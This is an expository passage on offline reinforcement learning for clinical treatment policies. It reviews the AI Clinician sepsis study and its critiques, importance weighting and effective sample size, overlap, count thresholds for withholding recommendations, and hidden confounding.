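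1. They split up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. K-means clustering sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the states.
3. They gave each drug five levels. One was for no dose, and the other four each held a quarter of the doses that doctors had given, sorted from smallest to largest. The two drugs together made 25 possible actions.
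4. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing along the way.
5. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and used these frequencies to compute the policy with the highest expected reward.

This design has 18,750 state-action pairs. The training set was 80 per cent of the Boston admissions, at about 14 steps each, so each pair would have had about ten records if they were spread evenly. Komorowski and colleagues kept the number of states below 1,000 to avoid nearly empty ones. They also excluded state-action pairs that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

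On the test hospitals, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended. The policy recommended vasopressors in 30 per cent of steps, while the doctors used them in 17 per cent.

### Six records against 161

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the policy from its published code and looked for states where it recommended treatments doctors rarely gave. In one such state, most of the patients' measurements were close to normal. Doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor.

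The state appeared 632 times in the training data. Doctors had made the common choice 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. They had given the recommended treatment six times, one more than the minimum of five needed to keep it on the list. It looked best because all six patients survived.

Six survivors are very weak evidence. If both treatments had a survival rate of 92 per cent, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound on survival is 61 per cent for six out of six and about 88 per cent for 148 out of 161. The lower-bound rule from the proofs would therefore have kept the doctors' usual treatment.

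Ji and colleagues also read the notes of a patient who had been in this state. She was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were giving her drugs to *remove* fluid. The recommended treatment would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs, so in this case the low count did point to a bad recommendation.

The policy often recommended treatments that doctors had rarely given. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had given it 1.5 per cent of the time, or 6.4 times per state on average, compared with 154.5 times for their usual choice. These states made up 26.2 per cent of the training data. Doctors' usual choice involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. Since every treatment on the list had at least five records, requiring at least ten records would have removed at least 70 of these 100 recommendations.

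Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had already defended the policy against criticism that it made odd choices. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding, since the share was 5 per cent or less in the other 237 states. The share is also little evidence of reliability without the number of records in the state, because 5 per cent of 200 records is only ten. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses to patients.

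The counts depend on how the clustering divides the patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis policy with 100 clusters, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. A patient whose treatment looks well recorded under one clustering may therefore fall in a sparse group under another.

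### Importance weights and effective sample size

The new policy's estimated value of 84.5 comes from *importance weighting*. This method relies on patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, and counts them more heavily to make up for those whose treatment didn't. In its basic form, a patient's weight is

w = product over steps of π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, and β(a|s) is the doctors' probability. This is the same kind of ratio as in the concentrability coefficient, but it covers a whole course of treatment.

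Suppose there is only one decision, and doctors gave a certain drug to 10 of 1,000 similar patients. A new policy would give it to everyone. Each of the 10 patients then has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and the other 990 have a weight of zero. The *effective sample size* is

(Σw)² / Σw² = (10 × 100)² / (10 × 100²) = 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10

so the estimate is about as precise as an ordinary average over ten patients. Uneven weights make it worse. If one of the ten had a weight of 910 and the other nine had 10 each, the total would still be 1,000, but the effective sample size would be 1.2. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out, the largest weights go to courses of treatment that the new policy favours and doctors rarely gave. The estimate is therefore least precise for the policies that change most.

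Long courses of treatment shrink the usable sample quickly because few patients' treatment matches the new policy at every step. Gottesman and colleagues measured this effect for a sepsis policy they built much like the AI Clinician, with 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. The effective sample size would be at most 25, and lower if those patients' weights differed. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

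The 25 patients who match are also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never treating anyone ranked above every other policy because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need no treatment.

The original sepsis study had found a high value for the same "zero-drug" policy. In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues attributed this to the same selection of healthy patients. They argued that this bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the specific charge but doesn't show that the patients who matched the AI Clinician were typical in other ways.

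The study also softened its policy so that no patient's weight would be exactly zero, taking the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the rest of the time. In a state where doctors choose each of two doses half the time, a dose that matches the recommendation multiplies the patient's weight by 1.98, and a mismatch multiplies it by about 0.0008 if the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly. A single mismatch leaves a patient with about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient who matched, so softening adds very little information.

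The lower mortality among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones isn't good evidence either. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own policy, random treatment and no treatment, and all three graphs showed the lowest mortality where the actual dose matched the policy's. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recorded doses were small, so almost any policy would produce this pattern.

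Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped develop the AI Clinician, co-wrote that critique and a short paper that followed it, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). Gottesman and colleagues advise readers of such studies to ask whether the program had all the information that doctors used, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future. They conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to the doctors' has a larger effective sample.

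The effective sample can be small even in a large registry. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots and lower cholesterol. Although there were only two decisions per patient, the effective sample was 0.21 per cent of the total, or about 94 patients, partly because doctors had used some of the treatments on only about 2 per cent of patients. Rhee proposes not relying on importance weights when the effective sample is below 10 per cent of the total.

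The usual alternative is *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a new value model to predict the return of a fixed policy. It uses every patient and needs no importance weights, but it learns through Bellman updates, so it can also make errors where the log has no data. It is still much better than trusting the values a policy learned during training. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that those values estimated an improvement over doctors 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did.

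### Overlap

Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments from records have a name for the coverage they need. *Overlap* means that, for every kind of patient in the comparison, each treatment was possible:

0 < P(treatment | recorded facts about the patient) < 1

This is the support condition from offline reinforcement learning, applied to the treatments being compared. If doctors always operate on patients with a burst appendix, we can't learn from any number of their records how such patients would do without surgery.

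Overlap can hold and still leave very little data. In the example with 1,000 patients, everyone had a 1 per cent chance of getting the drug, which satisfies overlap but gives an effective sample of ten. Researchers therefore often require the chance of treatment to fall within a stricter range. In one of his analyses, Rhee kept only patients whose estimated chance was between 10 and 90 per cent, which left 9,900 of 44,974.

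One way to build this requirement into a policy is to look for disagreement among doctors. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) trains a model to predict how doctors will treat patients with low blood pressure. A state counts as a decision point only if the records contain enough similar patients and the model can't predict their treatment well. The policy makes recommendations only at those points, where the records allow a comparison.

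### Withholding recommendations

A hospital policy has an option that a robot's usually lacks, which is to say nothing and leave the decision to a doctor. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, allow a policy to recommend an action only if

n(s, a) ≥ N and estimated Q(s, a) ≥ estimated V(s)

where n is the count, N is the threshold, and both values assume that doctors make all the later decisions. If no action passes, the output is "DEFER". The method resembles SPIBB, which returns to the behaviour policy where counts are low, but it doesn't need to know the doctors' probabilities during training.

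Sharma and colleagues also identify a case in which caution about sparse data is a mistake. Suppose 100 patients received a treatment, 90 of them survived, and each went through a different series of states afterwards. These records give the survival rate to within about 3 percentage points, even though each later state appears only once. A density filter that requires ten records in each state would set the value of every later state to zero and reject the treatment. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by requiring many records only where the policy makes a choice.

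Yan (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argues that restricting only the actions can still let a patient drift into states that doctors' records don't cover. Yan's method therefore keeps both states and actions inside the region that the records support. Yan reports that, on sepsis records from the same Boston hospital, it handled out-of-distribution cases significantly better than the methods it was compared with.

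Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of the policy. If the program changes one treatment and doctors then continue as usual, the recorded outcomes already include everything that followed. If the program also changes the later treatments, those outcomes no longer apply, and evaluating the policy requires data from the later states.

In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tested a count threshold on hourly records of only 78 children. The children were on ECMO, a life-support machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. For each of four controls, such as blood flow, the policy chose whether to increase the setting, decrease it or leave it alone. The researchers grouped similar states into clusters and tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 records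 for each action in a cluster. When an action had fewer records than the threshold, the policy chose it as often as doctors had.

The thresholded policy disagreed with doctors 71 per cent less than the same algorithm without a threshold. Its estimated value was 1.28 units higher than that of imitation, on a scale where a child's first abnormal neurological score carries a penalty of 5. The lower disagreement follows largely from the design, because the policy copies doctors wherever data are sparse. A fairer test would compare the policy with one that copies doctors equally often but in randomly chosen states. The higher value is an estimate from fitted Q-evaluation, so it isn't a measured benefit to any child.

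The threshold counts hours instead of children. The average record lasted 80 hours, and a child's condition may change little overnight, so 15 hours could all come from one child. Counting each child once per cluster would measure support better. Each control also has its own count, so the policy could recommend a combination of changes that no doctor had ever made, even if each change was common on its own.

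*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) also uses a density penalty, in this case to keep a policy for weaning patients from mechanical heart pumps away from unfamiliar regions. The paper evaluates the policy on simulated patients instead of with importance weights because the weights can become arbitrarily large for actions doctors rarely took, and estimates of the doctors' probabilities are also worst for those actions. A simulator avoids the weights, but one trained on the same records would also be least accurate for those actions.

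None of these studies treated patients according to the new policy. They show that a program can detect when it has little data and withhold a recommendation, but they do not yet show that this improves patients' outcomes.

### Plentiful data and missing facts

Doctors know things the record leaves out, such as how a patient looks or what the family has said. If such a fact affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is a *hidden confounder*, and estimates can be badly wrong even where data are plentiful. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls hidden confounding the core problem in learning from acute care, because the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures.

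Suppose 10,000 patients look identical in the record, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are severely ill. The doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 4,500 patients, 60% survive | 500 patients, 95% survive | 5,000 patients, 63.5% survive |
| Without the drug | 500 patients, 50% survive | 4,500 patients, 90% survive | 5,000 patients, 86% survive |

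The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. A program given only the last column would estimate that the drug lowers survival by 22.5 points. Each treatment has 5,000 records, overlap looks perfect, and the effective sample size for treating everyone is 5,000. The standard error of the difference is less than 1 point, and adding more patients would shrink it without correcting the estimate. An ensemble wouldn't help, because all its members would learn from the same misleading averages.

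Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, describe a system that offers several treatments, estimates its confidence in each and flags those that were rare in training. The policies it learned from real data were biased against aggressive treatment, because patients who received more treatment were also more likely to die. Flagging rare treatments didn't remove that bias. To reduce it, the researchers had to change how the policy was learned.

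Ji and colleagues describe a patient who died within 90 days, although all five of their simulations under the AI Clinician's policy predicted that he would survive. His notes showed advanced lung cancer, which wasn't among the variables the program used. No choice of fluid and vasopressor doses was likely to have saved him.

The stroke study measured how much of an apparent improvement can come from differences in severity. Rhee's policy appeared to improve outcomes one year after a stroke by 0.0133, in units where a one-point change on the standard disability scale is worth 0.167. The gain was statistically significant and passed a common check on how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain it. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from facts recorded before treatment. When Rhee rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, the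 gain fell to −0.0004.

Better overlap didn't protect against this. In a separate analysis of outcomes at three months, the same adjustment removed 75 per cent of the apparent benefit among all patients and 90 per cent among the 9,900 with good overlap. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27 per cent by Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to account for the fall. Rhee could adjust for severity because it was recorded, but the same can't be done for factors missing from the record.

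Recording more facts about each patient helps, but it leaves fewer patients in each group. Ten yes-or-no facts would divide the 10,000 patients into 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten patients per group on average. Coarse groups have high counts because they combine different kinds of patients, so grouping coarsely can both produce a reassuring count and hide a confounder.

### Treatments that are rare for a reason

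A treatment may be rare because doctors know it is harmful. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treated such patients aggressively, and many died anyway. With almost no records of the alternative, the algorithm estimated that leaving them untreated might be better. Requiring a minimum number of records would block this recommendation. The low count is also evidence against the recommendation, because it reflects what doctors know about untreated sepsis.

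The few records of a harmful treatment can also make it look safe. Suppose doctors avoid a blood thinner after a certain kind of injury, except in 20 patients whose scans showed no bleeding, and all 20 recover. If the scans aren't in the record, the drug appears to work every time for an injury where it would usually be dangerous. A threshold of ten recorded cases would allow the policy to recommend it to everyone with that injury. A threshold of 50 would prevent this, but it would also block a good new treatment that only 20 patients had received.
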